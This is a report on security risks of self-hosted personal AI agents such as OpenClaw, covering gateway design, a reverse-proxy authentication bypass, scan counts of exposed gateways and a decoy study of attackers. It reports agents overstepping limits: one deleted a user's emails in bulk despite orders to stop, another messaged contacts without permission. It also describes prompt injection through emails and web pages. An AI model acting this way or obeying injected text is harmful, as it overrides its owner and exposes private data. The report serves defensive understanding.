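# Security Risks of Self-Hosted Personal AI Agents on Always-On Cloud Servers

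## What a self-hosted personal agent is and what runs on its server

A self-hosted personal agent is an AI assistant that runs on a machine its user controls and can act through the user's accounts and tools. The user writes to it from a chat app such as Telegram or WhatsApp. The agent sends the message to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, and carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as searching a mailbox or running a command. It runs continuously and can start work on a timer, without a message from the user.

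A self-hosted personal agent needs standing access to the accounts it works with, and most of its security problems follow from that. Its server stores logins and past conversations, and also runs a program that executes commands from a model. The model cannot reliably distinguish the owner's instructions from a stranger's.

### OpenClaw and similar agents

More is publicly known about OpenClaw, free software with public source code, than about any other such agent. Peter Steinberger started it in Austria in November 2025 as a small tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, traced its names through the version history of its introductory file: Warelay on 24 November, Clawdis in December, Clawdbot in early January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. By then it had over 114,000 stars (bookmarks by users of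 the code-hosting site GitHub), and by mid-February it had 196,000. On 15 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised that the project would be housed in a foundation and stay open source. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) gave a count of over 330,000 stars in May. The foundation was set up in July as a US nonprofit, with Steinberger still making the technical decisions. Version 2.0 came out in August 2026 and contained roughly half of all the code changes the project had ever accepted. OpenClaw counted 933 contributors to the release.

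The number of people who run OpenClaw is harder to establish. In July, OpenClaw claimed 4.5 million new agents a week but didn't define what it was counting. TechSpot noted that in the top-voted comment about version 2.0 on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, a user asked who was still using it. Development has continued, with another release, *v2026.10.1*, in October.

"Claw" has become a common name for the whole category, as Willison observed in February. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, is a similar agent whose documentation describes its own gateway and a database of past sessions. ZeroClaw is a single program that has built-in isolation for the agent's commands and connects to more than 30 chat services, according to its October 2026 entry in the software directory OpenAlternative. NanoClaw is designed to be small, and its core had about 4,000 lines of code when the AI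 researcher Andrej Karpathy looked at it in February, few enough for one person to read. NVIDIA's NemoClaw and Microsoft's Scout are built on OpenClaw itself.

### The gateway and the secrets it uses

The gateway is the agent's long-running central process. It authenticates callers, holds settings and sessions (the ongoing conversations), and passes work to the model and the tools. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes one gateway per machine, which handles all the chat connections. The owner manages the gateway through the control page, a browser interface that OpenClaw calls the Control UI.

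The control page talks to the gateway over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that either side can send data at any time. This suits a program that reports on its work as it goes. By default, the gateway accepts these connections only on loopback, the network address (127.0.0.1, or localhost) that programs on the same machine use to reach each other. Other computers cannot connect to that address directly.

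A gateway setup commonly involves three kinds of secrets. An API key is a string that lets a program use a paid or private service, such as a model provider, in the owner's name. The provider bills the owner for anything done with the key. An OAuth token lets a program act in a user's account, such as a mailbox, without knowing the password. The user grants the token on a login page, often for limited kinds of access. The gateway token is a long string that gives anyone who presents it access to the gateway.

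All three normally work for anyone who has them. The receiving service checks the string but can't independently verify who sent it, so a thief with a copy has the owner's access until the secret expires or someone revokes it. OpenClaw adds a second check to its gateway. Every client device has an identity and must sign a fresh random value when it connects. A new device also needs the owner's approval, after which the gateway issues it a device token for later connections. For convenience, direct loopback connections can skip the approval step, but they still need the gateway's token or password.

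### One message, from the phone to the reply

Suppose the owner's brother has asked which iPad the owner bought for their father. The owner, away from home, messages the agent on Telegram and asks it to find the receipt in the owner's email and send the brother the answer on WhatsApp. OpenClaw's announcement of version 2.0 includes a similar example.

**The chat app.** The message travels encrypted from the phone to Telegram, but Telegram's servers can read it because the app's end-to-end encryption does not cover chats with bots. The gateway collects the message using a bot token, a string that Telegram issues when someone registers a bot. Anyone with a copy of the token could read new messages to the bot and write as the bot. On WhatsApp, the gateway joins an account as a linked device, much as WhatsApp's own desktop program does, so WhatsApp cannot read the messages it relays. But the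 stored login gives access to the whole account, and if the owner linked a personal one, anyone who steals the login gets the owner's own conversations.

A small adapter in the gateway converts the message into a common format. Voice notes become text at this point, as freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains. The gateway then handles each session's messages one at a time, since handling two at once could produce conflicting actions. It also checks whether the sender is on the list of people allowed to give the agent orders. The owner's Telegram account serves as the credential, with no gateway token required, so anyone holding the owner's unlocked phone can command the agent. From this step on, the message is unencrypted in the server's memory, where whoever administers the machine can access it.

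**The assembled context.** A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so each request from the gateway must include everything the model should take into account, which is called the context. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the contents of the system prompt, which opens the context: OpenClaw's base instructions, text about the available skills, the agent's own files, and any settings for that run. The recent conversation follows the system prompt.

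A skill is an add-on of instructions, and often scripts, that extends what the agent can do. The agent's own files are plain text. NVIDIA's *Workspace Files* describes the main ones: one sets the agent's personality and rules of behaviour, another collects facts and preferences the agent has learned about its user, and a third holds long-term memory distilled from a folder of daily notes. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a research group's account of the agents it runs, notes that editing these files is enough to change an agent's behaviour, with no programming. Anyone who gains write access can therefore change it too. The files also create a privacy risk, because a one-line question about an iPad can leave the server with the owner's habits and last week's notes attached.

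Context has a size limit, and when a conversation exceeds it, the software condenses the older part, which can remove instructions. This happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, an AI researcher who had told OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion but delete nothing until told. The inbox was so large that it triggered condensing, which removed the instruction. The agent then began deleting messages in bulk while Yue typed orders to stop.

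The gateway then sends the context to a model provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, using an API key or, for a subscription, an OAuth token. The provider reads all of it. OpenClaw 2.0 has an incognito mode that keeps the conversation out of the normal transcript on disk. However, *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that the model provider still receives every message and that the gateway's operator can watch the work live.

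Many owners put a model router between the gateway and the model providers. The router is a service that forwards requests to various providers and returns their answers, and the owner gives the gateway a key for it. Nous Research's *Agent Loop Internals* lists one such router, OpenRouter, among the services Hermes Agent can use. TLS, the usual web encryption, protects a connection between two endpoints, and the gateway's connection ends at the router. The router decrypts the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. An eavesdropper on either connection cannot read the text, but the router could read and alter all of it.

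**The tool call.** The model first responds to the iPad question with a tool call, a structured instruction that the agent carries out. Here, the instruction is to run the mail program and search for the receipt. OpenClaw checks that the arguments have the form the tool expects, which catches errors such as a missing field or a number where text should be. It doesn't check whether the action is a good idea.

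Under auto-approval, an agent's tool calls run without a person confirming each one, so bad actions can run before anyone has a chance to catch them. According to its security guidance as of May 2026, OpenClaw allowed commands on the gateway's machine to run this way by default. This was a deliberate choice, because the product is designed for one trusted operator per gateway. The owner can instead require confirmation or run the commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what they can reach. A sandboxed command can still use any access the owner has given the sandbox, so it can read mail if the sandbox has the mail login.

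The mail program sends its OAuth token to the email company, which treats the search as the owner's own. The company returns the receipt, perhaps with other messages that matched. The gateway then adds the text to the context and calls the model again, which sends the emails to the model provider and to the router, if there is one.

Outsiders can also reach the model through this second call. Prompt injection is text in something the agent reads that makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. Wang and colleagues describe an agent summarising a web page in which someone has hidden an instruction to disclose the agent's context. An email can carry such an instruction too, and its sender needs only the owner's address, not a password or token. The model receives the owner's request and the outsider's text as a single sequence of text.

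**The reply.** If all goes well, the model makes another tool call, which sends the answer to the brother through the WhatsApp login. It then writes a short confirmation, which the gateway sends to the owner using the Telegram bot token. The gateway saves the exchange, including results that the tools returned, to the server's disk. Before version 2.0 it stored these transcripts as text files, and since then it has stored them in an SQLite database file on the same disk. A copy of part of a private mailbox therefore stays on the server after the brother has his answer.

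### The control page, nodes and timed work

The iPad errand used a bot token, a model key, a mail token and a WhatsApp login. It didn't use the gateway token because the owner connected through Telegram. The control page requires that token, or a password in its place, and offers far more than chat. In February 2026, Willison's copy had menus for the agent's channels, sessions, scheduled jobs, skills, nodes, configuration and logs. Version 2.0 reorganised the page around the conversation, with files, pending approvals and terminals beside it. An intruder who reaches a terminal can run commands directly, without having to trick the model.

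The gateway can also run commands on nodes, which are other devices paired with it. A node can be a phone or a computer, and it may give the gateway access to its camera, location or screen recording. On a paired Mac, the gateway can run system commands, which OpenClaw's guidance calls remote code execution. Pairing establishes trust in the device but doesn't set up approval for each later command, so any such limit has to come from the gateway's command policy and the Mac's own settings. An attacker who breaks into the rented server may therefore also gain access to a laptop in the owner's home.

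The agent can also start work without a message from the user. OpenClaw wakes it periodically, about every 30 minutes according to the Bau Lab, and also runs jobs at set times. A parent might have the agent watch the inbox for school emails and send a Telegram message when homework is due. Each run, which may happen overnight, assembles context and makes model and tool calls in the same way as the iPad errand.

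### Why people rent a server for it

An agent can run scheduled tasks only while its computer is on. When Anthropic added scheduled tasks to its desktop assistant Cowork in February 2026, they ran only while the computer was on and the app was open. Willison, who considered scheduling one of the main attractions of agents like OpenClaw, immediately wished for a cloud version. To keep their agents running, some owners buy a small computer, typically a Mac mini or a Raspberry Pi, and leave it on at home. Others rent a virtual private server, a share of a data-centre machine that the customer administers like a separate computer. OpenClaw publishes installation guides for several hosting providers, including Azure, DigitalOcean, Google Cloud, Hetzner, Hostinger and Oracle.

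Renting a server can also improve security, because the agent's commands run on a separate machine from the owner's family photographs and saved browser passwords, provided the owner does not copy these over or pair the laptop as a node. OpenClaw's guidance recommends one user per machine or virtual server. However, a rented server usually has a public internet address, and the customer has to administer it without physical access. Yue could not stop the deletions from the phone and ran to the Mac mini, but a cloud customer would have to log in remotely or shut the server down through the hosting company.

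The gateway listens on the server's loopback address, so the owner needs a way to reach it from a browser on another machine. OpenClaw's preferred method is a virtual private network (VPN), which joins the two machines in a closed network. It also offers an SSH tunnel, which carries the browser's traffic to the server inside an encrypted remote login. With either method, the gateway can stay closed to the public internet. Another common arrangement is a reverse proxy, a server that receives outside connections and forwards them to a program behind it. The browser's encrypted connection ends at the proxy. If the proxy runs on the same machine as the gateway, it forwards the traffic over loopback, so connections from anywhere in the world reach the gateway from 127.0.0.1, the address of the machine itself.

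## How a private gateway becomes reachable from the internet

By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the server it runs on. An owner who wants to open the control page from home can accidentally undo this restriction by changing the listening address, loosening a firewall, running the gateway in Docker, or putting a reverse proxy in front of it.

### Listening addresses and firewalls

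A server usually has several network addresses, including loopback and a public one, and each program on it listens on some or all of them. OpenClaw's "lan" setting makes the gateway listen on all of them. On a home network, this opens the gateway to other devices in the house, but the router normally blocks connections from the internet. A rented server with a public address has no such router, so the same setting can expose the gateway to the whole internet.

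The gateway also handles everything through a single port, the numbered endpoint that outside programs connect to. According to OpenClaw, that port carries the control page, the WebSocket, ordinary web requests and an area for displaying web content, which can include arbitrary scripts. An owner who opens the port for one of these also exposes the others.

A firewall can still block the port. Many hosting companies offer one that filters traffic before it reaches the server, and the server's operating system has its own. A rule that lets in all traffic doesn't expose a gateway on loopback, so an owner may add one while troubleshooting and forget it. If the owner later switches the gateway to "lan", only its own login protects it from the internet. OpenClaw advises anyone who must use that setting to admit only a short list of source addresses. In early 2026, Marr reported in *Clawdbot (Moltbot)*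 that misconfigured servers at several cloud providers were exposing API keys, tokens and sometimes whole configuration files.

### Docker ports that bypass the firewall

Docker runs a program in a container, a packaged environment that normally has its own network. The server cannot reach the container's own loopback address, so for the control page to work, the gateway usually has to listen on the container's other address and Docker has to publish the port, which means forwarding connections from a port on the server to the container. By default, Docker publishes the port on all of the server's addresses.

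Ubuntu's usual firewall tool, UFW, does not reliably block these connections. Its ordinary rules apply to traffic addressed to the server itself, but the server forwards traffic for a published Docker port to a container, so those rules don't apply to it. UFW can therefore list the port as blocked while strangers connect to it. The hosting company's firewall doesn't have this problem because it filters the traffic before Docker receives it.

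OpenClaw recommends putting the rules in a list that Docker reserves for its users, which the system checks before Docker's own rules. Its example allows connections from private address ranges and to the two standard web ports, then drops all other new connections. Such rules can fail in two ways. IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, has a separate set of rules, so a port closed over IPv4 may remain open over IPv6. Network interface names also vary between servers, and a rule that names the wrong interface has no effect. OpenClaw suggests scanning the server's public address afterwards to see which ports are reachable. An owner can often avoid the problem by publishing the port only on the server's loopback address.

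### The reverse-proxy fault

A gateway can also become public while it still listens on loopback. Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester and founder of the security firm Dvuln, described this fault on X in January 2026, after a search found hundreds of exposed gateways. In a news report by Connor Jones, quoted in *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026), O'Reilly said that eight of the gateways examined by hand had no authentication and gave full access to run commands. The others had varying levels of protection.

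Suppose a stranger at 203.0.113.10 visits the owner's reverse proxy, which runs on the same server as the gateway. The forwarded connection reaches the gateway from 127.0.0.1. The proxy can record the stranger's address in a header (a labelled line sent with the request), usually X-Forwarded-For.

Anyone can forge a header, so the gateway used this one only when it came from an address on a list of trusted proxies. The list was empty by default, and when it was empty, the gateway ignored the header and used the connection's own address, 127.0.0.1. It therefore classified the stranger as a program on its own machine.

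The gateway treated local connections differently because they normally come from the owner's own programs. It approved their devices automatically. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) traced the code's history and found that the gateway also ran without authentication if the owner had set neither a token nor a password. This was convenient on a machine that no one else could reach, but behind a proxy it could give every visitor the owner's access.

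Accounts differ on whether a token would have protected a gateway. Fogel and Cohen write that proxied connections bypassed authentication entirely. O'Reilly and Steinberger (2026), in their note on the fix, *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy*, write only that they could "potentially" do so. The code supports the narrower account, because the fix adds a refusal only for gateways with authentication turned off. A gateway with a token probably still required it, but would then have approved the stranger's device without asking the owner.

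### What an intruder could read and do

An intruder could request the gateway's configuration, which included the model providers' API keys, the gateway's own token or password, and the credentials for Telegram, Discord and Slack. Fogel and Cohen found that the code had never masked any of them, on the assumption that anyone who had logged in was trustworthy. The intruder could also retrieve the conversation history and list the nodes paired with the gateway. If the agent handles email, the history can contain private messages from people who have never used OpenClaw.

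In a post on X quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), O'Reilly warned that an attacker could retrieve months of private messages and attachments this way. The attacker could impersonate the owner to their contacts, add messages to ongoing conversations, and send data out through the agent's existing connections, where it would look like normal traffic. The attacker could also filter out messages or change the agent's replies before the owner read them, so an owner who relied on the agent to report trouble might see nothing wrong.

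Closing the proxy route would not have undone the damage, since copied API keys and bot tokens keep working until the owner replaces them.

### How the fix works

O'Reilly wrote and submitted the fix, which the project adopted on 26 January. The gateway now checks whether a request has a forwarding header and whether its sender is on the trusted list. For connections from 127.0.0.1, the results are as follows.

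| Connection | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| No forwarding header | Local | Local |
| Forwarding header, proxy not on the list | Local | Not local, and refused if authentication is off |
| Forwarding header, proxy on the list | Depends on the address in the header | Depends on the address in the header |

The second row is the case O'Reilly reported. The gateway still doesn't trust the address in an unlisted proxy's header, but it treats the header's presence as evidence that the connection came from elsewhere. It also logs a warning that the owner should fill in the list.

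Bitdefender described the original problem as a "classic deployment misconfiguration", and filling in the list correctly would have prevented it. But OpenClaw added the section on reverse proxies to its security guide in the same patch that fixed the problem, so the earlier guide would not have told owners to fill in the list. O'Reilly told 404 Media, in *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, that proxy trust problems had affected ordinary software for decades.

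The fix does not cover a proxy that sends no forwarding header (first row of the table), which the gateway still mistakes for a local program. Nginx, a widely used proxy, adds the header only if configured to. Current versions of OpenClaw normally require a token or password even from local programs, so the main remaining danger is that the gateway automatically approves a new device.

The same assumption appeared in OpenClaw's code for BlueBubbles, software that connects the agent to Apple's iMessage. BlueBubbles delivers incoming messages to OpenClaw through a password-protected web address. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) records that OpenClaw skipped the password for any request from loopback. When OpenClaw ran behind a proxy, a stranger could therefore send the agent fake messages. O'Reilly's fix did not cover this code, which used a separate check for whether a request was local.

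### Why the proxy must overwrite the header

Putting the proxy on the trusted list solves the problem only if the proxy writes the X-Forwarded-For header correctly. The header can hold a list of addresses because a request may pass through several proxies, and each proxy adds the address that connected to it to the right end of the list. A visitor can also send a request that already contains the header with an invented address.

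A proxy that overwrites the header replaces any false address the visitor supplied with the real one, while a proxy that appends to the header leaves the false address on the left and adds the real one after it. OSV's *GHSA-2rgf-hm63-5qph* (2026) describes how OpenClaw, up to version 2026.2.19-2, used the left-most address when a request came from a trusted proxy. Behind an appending proxy, a visitor could supply a loopback address, and the gateway could then classify them as local. The visitor could also change the address between requests to get around limits on login attempts. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.2.21. OSV rated the flaw as medium, partly because OpenClaw already told owners to make their proxies overwrite the header.

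A related flaw followed in March. According to GitLab's *GHSA-844j-xrrq-wgh4* (2026), the gateway could accept forged loopback entries as a visitor's origin even with the trusted list in place. Using an overwriting proxy is safer than relying on the gateway to pick the right entry, because the proxy removes forged entries before the gateway reads them.

Some third-party advice makes the gateway less secure. The ClawKit guide, for example, offers a fix for Docker users whose gateway requires device approval even though they have a valid token. But its sample configuration puts every IPv4 address on the trusted proxy list and sets the gateway to listen on "lan". Anyone who can reach the port then counts as a trusted proxy and can supply the client address that the gateway checks. Listing only the proxy's own address avoids this.

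### Current defaults and when they changed

Loopback was already the default in January 2026, and the main change since then has been to authentication. On 26 January the project stopped allowing the gateway to run without a token or password, and removed the setting that turned authentication off.

That setting soon came back in a more limited role. In version 2026.2.19, OpenClaw (2026) made the gateway create and save a token at startup if the owner had not configured authentication, but let owners explicitly choose no authentication for a gateway on loopback. A test release at the end of March removed another exception for programs on the same machine, so local programs that bypass an owner's login proxy no longer get in automatically (OpenClaw, 2026).

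By May 2026, the gateway required authentication by default and refused WebSocket connections if it had no valid way to check them. Setup creates a token even for a gateway on loopback. A gateway that listens beyond loopback also needs a list of the web addresses from which browsers may use the control page. Version 2026.9.3 still listened on loopback by default, according to ClawBeat's *I Gave OpenClaw Access to My Mac* (2026), a summary of one user's September test. These measures do not protect owners who still run a version from before 26 January.

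### Ways to reach the agent remotely

**SSH tunnel.** The owner logs in to the server over SSH and forwards a port on their laptop to the gateway's loopback port. The gateway's settings don't change, and strangers can reach the server's SSH service but not the gateway. OpenClaw's *Remote access (SSH, tunnels, and tailnets)* presents this as the fallback for any machine that needs access.

When the owner's browser connects through the tunnel, it looks like a local program to the gateway, as the stranger did behind the proxy. The gateway's assumption is reasonable here because opening the tunnel takes an SSH login, and someone with the owner's login can usually read the gateway's files anyway. Security therefore depends on the SSH key and the laptop that stores it. While the tunnel is open, other programs on the laptop can also connect to the gateway, and a malicious web page in the owner's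 browser may be able to attempt a connection.

Tailscale is a VPN service. Its Serve feature gives the control page an HTTPS address inside the owner's private network and forwards requests to the gateway over loopback. This is more convenient than opening a tunnel each time.

By default, Serve also lets visitors open the control page with their Tailscale identity instead of the gateway token. Tailscale adds the visitor's login name to the request, and OpenClaw checks with the Tailscale program on the server that the name matches the visitor's address. Security then depends on the Tailscale account, the devices signed in to it and every program on the server, since a hostile local program might imitate Tailscale's headers. OpenClaw recommends requiring the token or password if untrusted code may run there.

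This login without a token was meant only for the control page's WebSocket. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32045* (2026) reports that affected versions also accepted it for ordinary web requests, so someone already inside the private network could make those requests without a token. Another Tailscale feature, Funnel, publishes the page to the whole internet. OpenClaw Course's *Lesson 6. Remote Access* tells owners who use Funnel to set a strong password. OpenClaw's own checklist includes Funnel among the public exposures to fix immediately.

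A reverse proxy can require visitors to sign in, for example with a Google account, before it forwards their requests to the gateway. This works from any browser without extra software, but anyone on the internet can reach the login page. If the proxy encrypts traffic but has no login, strangers can also reach the gateway's own login and could try to exploit any flaw in it.

In OpenClaw's trusted-proxy mode, the proxy's login replaces the gateway token. The proxy puts the user's name in a header, and the gateway accepts it if the request came from a listed address. OpenClaw's *Trusted proxy* warns that this hands authentication over to the proxy. The control page can then connect without device approval, and if the owner names no permitted users, the gateway admits everyone the proxy lets through. The owner must also block every other route to the gateway. OpenClaw's security check always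 marks this mode as critical, even when it is set up correctly. For a single user, OpenClaw suggests considering Tailscale Serve instead.

Running this kind of proxy on the gateway's own server brings back the loopback problem. The trusted list then has to include 127.0.0.1, which every other program on the server can use. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832* explains that before OpenClaw 2026.5.18, any of those programs could connect directly and claim to be a signed-in user. OpenClaw now rejects such logins from loopback unless the owner allows them with a separate setting. An owner who allows them has to trust every program on the server, including any command that a malicious email gets the agent to run.

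## How many gateways were exposed and who attacked them

Between January and October 2026, internet scans found tens of thousands of OpenClaw control pages that anyone could load in a browser. The gateway behind such a page may still require a token or password before a stranger can use it. Attackers probed one decoy gateway within minutes of it going online, but there is much less public evidence that they got into real users' gateways.

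### How scanners recognise a gateway

Scanning companies try to connect to every public address on the internet, save the responses, and search them for signs of a particular program. OpenClaw is easy to recognise because its gateway sends a control page with a standard title and icon before anyone logs in. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted these pages by their titles. The title changed each time the project was renamed, so it roughly indicates the software's age.

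SecurityScorecard, a firm that rates companies' security, looked for the icon. It also searched encryption certificates and domain records for names connected with the project, according to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), which checked the firm's claims against OpenClaw's code.

Bitsight, another ratings firm, built a probe for OpenClaw's default port. Cruz explains in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that the firm's usual scanner checks hundreds of ports and takes a long time to cover the internet. The new probe took a few hours, so Bitsight could run it daily. But it would miss most gateways behind a reverse proxy, since proxies usually answer on the standard web ports.

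Some gateways also announce themselves through a service meant for devices on the same local network. Modat's *Moltbot Unmasked* (2026) found 1,487 machines whose announcements were visible from the internet in late January. Only 88 had a control page that outsiders could load.

### The published counts

Several of the best-known figures reached the public through second-hand reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported SecurityScorecard's first count, and Penligent's *The headline is about infrastructure, not autonomy* traced the larger counts that followed. The security blog CyberDesserts searched Censys's data in March for *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026). The security company Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) published results from Shodan and ZoomEye, two search engines for internet-connected machines.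 The latest count comes from Censys data that Axios reported in October, as summarised in ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Source | Method | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26–28 January | Modat | Web scan | Reachable control pages | 635 |
| 31 January | Censys | Page title | Reachable control pages | 21,639 |
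| 27 January–8 February | Bitsight, reported by Cruz | Daily probe of the default port | Distinct instances over the whole period | Over 30,000 |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard, reported by Infosecurity Magazine | Icon, certificates and domain records | Instances, on 28,663 addresses | 40,214 |
| Later in February | SecurityScorecard, reported by Penligent | Live dashboard | Instances | Over 135,000 |
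| 31 March | Censys data, searched by CyberDesserts | Software fingerprint on four ports | Instances that answered | 63,070 |
| May | Shodan, reported by Cyera | Not stated | Public-facing servers | About 65,000 |
| May | ZoomEye, reported by Cyera | Not stated | Public-facing servers | About 180,000 |
| October | Censys data, reported by ClawBeat | Not stated | Exposed control pages | Over 54,000 |

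Part of the early rise was real growth. Censys's count rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in under a week, and Bitsight's probe recorded a 177% increase between 27 and 28 January.

In the March data, about half of these gateways ran on servers rented from three Chinese cloud companies: 14,000 at Tencent, about 12,000 at Alibaba and 5,400 at Baidu. Cruz thought people were choosing cloud servers partly because online influencers recommended them.

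### Why the totals differ

Some counts include the same gateway more than once. SecurityScorecard's first count had 1.4 instances for every address, perhaps because one gateway can answer under several domain names. Bitsight's total is cumulative, so it still includes an OpenClaw server that someone tried for an afternoon in January and then deleted, and it may count a server twice if the owner rebuilt it at a new address. Some counts also include decoys. One of the control pages Modat found was on a machine with 25 open ports, which Modat identified as a trap for attackers.

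The figure of 135,000 comes from a dashboard that SecurityScorecard refreshed every 15 minutes. A later article reported a reading of more than 220,000. Such totals depend on the day and on how quickly the dashboard drops servers that have gone offline.

A figure of 245,000 also circulated, which appears to be the sum of Cyera's two results. Cyera listed them separately, and adding them can count the same server twice because Shodan and ZoomEye scan the same internet. If both results were right, there could be as few as 180,000 distinct servers.

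*ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, repeats reports of an even larger number, more than 500,000 internet-facing instances in late March. That is about eight times the number CyberDesserts found in Censys's data at the end of that month. The paper also lists over 15,000 instances as directly exploitable. This is close to the 15,200 that Penligent attributes to SecurityScorecard in February, so the paper may combine numbers from different scans.

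The available counts don't establish that exposure fell. CyberDesserts compared SecurityScorecard's 135,000 with its own 63,070 and concluded that exposure had fallen by 53% in six weeks, partly because owners had heeded the warnings. Some owners probably had, but the two numbers come from different scanners, and the March search covered only four ports, with all but 65 of the results on the default one. The October figure is lower still, but its method is not available. The March, May and October results from Censys and Shodan do suggest that more than 50,000 gateways were visible for much of the year. ZoomEye's result differs too much from the others to give a single total.

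Scans also miss gateways. Censys noted that many owners reportedly used Cloudflare's tunnelling service, which gives remote access without exposing the server's own address.

A widely shared map of OpenClaw's spread was simply false. Bitsight found that it showed terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

### From a visible page to a break-in

A visible control page shows that a stranger can reach the gateway's login. Censys found that most of the gateways it could see still required a token, but Rekt News described between 900 and 1,900 visible control pages as having no authentication.

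O'Reilly's hand-checked sample shows how misleading that can be. HackingPassion's *Three Names in Four Days and 1,800 Servers Leaking Credentials* reports that eight gateways were open, 47 had working authentication, and the rest fell in between. The size of that last group is unknown, but even without it, the open gateways would make up only 15% of the sample. The sample was small and predates the reverse-proxy fix, so the percentage can't be applied to later counts.

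Authentication can also be weak. When Cruz tested Bitsight's own copy of OpenClaw, it accepted the single letter "a" as a password.

In SecurityScorecard's February data, 78% of the control pages still had the Clawdbot or Moltbot name, so those gateways probably lacked some of the January security fixes. But an old version doesn't necessarily let a stranger in. One of the flaws SecurityScorecard cited, CVE-2026-25253, required the owner to open a malicious link. Conscia, an IT security company, says this attack also worked on gateways that listened only on loopback, because it went through the owner's browser. A count of visible gateways leaves those out, even though they were just as vulnerable to this flaw.

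SecurityScorecard's figures are hard to reconcile. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 63% of the deployments were vulnerable, but that the firm had linked only 1,493 to known vulnerabilities. The analysis of the firm's report gives a third figure of 12,812 instances vulnerable to remote code execution. None of the scanning methods the analysis lists tests whether an attack would work. The analysis also found that none of five other flaws listed on the firm's dashboard was exploitable in the February version of OpenClaw, though older versions may have been less secure.

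According to Conscia, the researcher Maor Dayan found 42,665 exposed instances and actively verified that 5,194 of them (12%) were vulnerable.

Verifying that a flaw exists doesn't show that anyone has exploited it. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 instances to "prior breach activity" by matching its scan against its records of earlier breaches. These matches don't show that attackers got in through OpenClaw. Cloud companies reassign IP addresses, so some of the records may concern a previous customer's server.

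### Pillar's decoy gateway

In late January 2026, Fogel and Cohen of Pillar Security put a decoy gateway on OpenClaw's default port and recorded what visitors sent. The first probes arrived within minutes. The traffic came from seven addresses, one of which sent 67% of it.

Some visitors tried prompt injection. Others bypassed the model and sent instructions to the gateway over its WebSocket. They first checked that the gateway was real, then requested lists of its agents, sessions, models and nodes, and finally tried to get its configuration or past conversations, or to run commands. Requests for the list of nodes made up 16% of all traffic, which Fogel and Cohen took as a sign that visitors were interested in moving from the gateway to the owner's other devices.

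Several visitors tried to bypass the login. Some asked to use an early version of the gateway's protocol, apparently hoping an unpatched gateway would accept weaker authentication. Others pretended to be the control page and requested administrator rights.

Fogel and Cohen concluded that the attackers had read OpenClaw's source code. The requests for nodes, conversations and paired devices support this, since each matches a real function in the gateway. Other visitors knew much less about OpenClaw. Some sent generic requests that might work on many kinds of server. The direct attempts to run commands would have failed on a real gateway because they used a format that OpenClaw's gateway doesn't support. Fogel and Cohen believe their sender had adapted an attack on a different AI tool by adding OpenClaw's file locations.

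A decoy records attempts, so it can't show how many real gateways attackers entered. Fogel and Cohen suggest that requests for the old protocol mean attackers were finding unpatched gateways, but an attacker could send the same requests everywhere without succeeding. They also published percentages without the total number of requests, and two-thirds of the traffic came from one address, so the results may mostly reflect one visitor's activity.

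The study also does not identify the attackers. One person can use several addresses, and an address may belong to a hacked machine. One visitor's software reported a Chinese language setting, but any program can send that. Some of the simplest probes may have come from researchers, since Bitsight began daily scans of the same port on 27 January. However, some visitors tried to read conversations and run commands, which a researcher would not need to do to count gateways.

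### Later probes and evidence of break-ins

On 31 March, CyberDesserts checked data from GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, and found 9,993 IP addresses scanning OpenClaw's default port. GreyNoise classed 3,282 of them as malicious. But other programs use the same port, so not all of these scanners were looking for OpenClaw.

Other attackers looked for the agent's files. *Scanning for AI Models* (Bruneau, 2026) reports 52 web requests between 10 March and 13 April for files in which OpenClaw and other AI tools keep secrets. The requests appeared to come from a single address, which had been scanning Bruneau's sensor since January. Such a request works only if a web server on the machine accidentally publishes the folder that contains the files. Modat found several servers with openly readable folders containing login material for Signal, Telegram and WhatsApp. A strong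 gateway token would not have protected those files, because a visitor could read them without contacting the gateway.

The most detailed account of someone getting in comes from MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, and describes access by the researcher who discovered the exposed control pages in January. The researcher could read credentials for connected services from OpenClaw's configuration, and gained full administrative control of the agent's container by giving the agent instructions through the chat window. An attacker could have done the same, but the account doesn't establish that one did.

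The security company Intruder says it confirmed "multiple instances" of attackers extracting API keys, email content and internal system information. This is the most direct claim that real users had data stolen, but Intruder doesn't give names, dates or the number of cases. It also says the attackers tricked the AI itself, which they could have done by sending a malicious message to a gateway that was never exposed.

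*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorted the weaknesses described in security reports about OpenClaw and found that 35.3% concerned access, such as weak logins or agents exceeding their permissions, and 18.4% concerned exposure. One user in the study had connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram, and it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. The owner could not tell from the messages alone whether an intruder had caused this or the agent had acted on its own.

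## How gateway tokens and passwords are stolen

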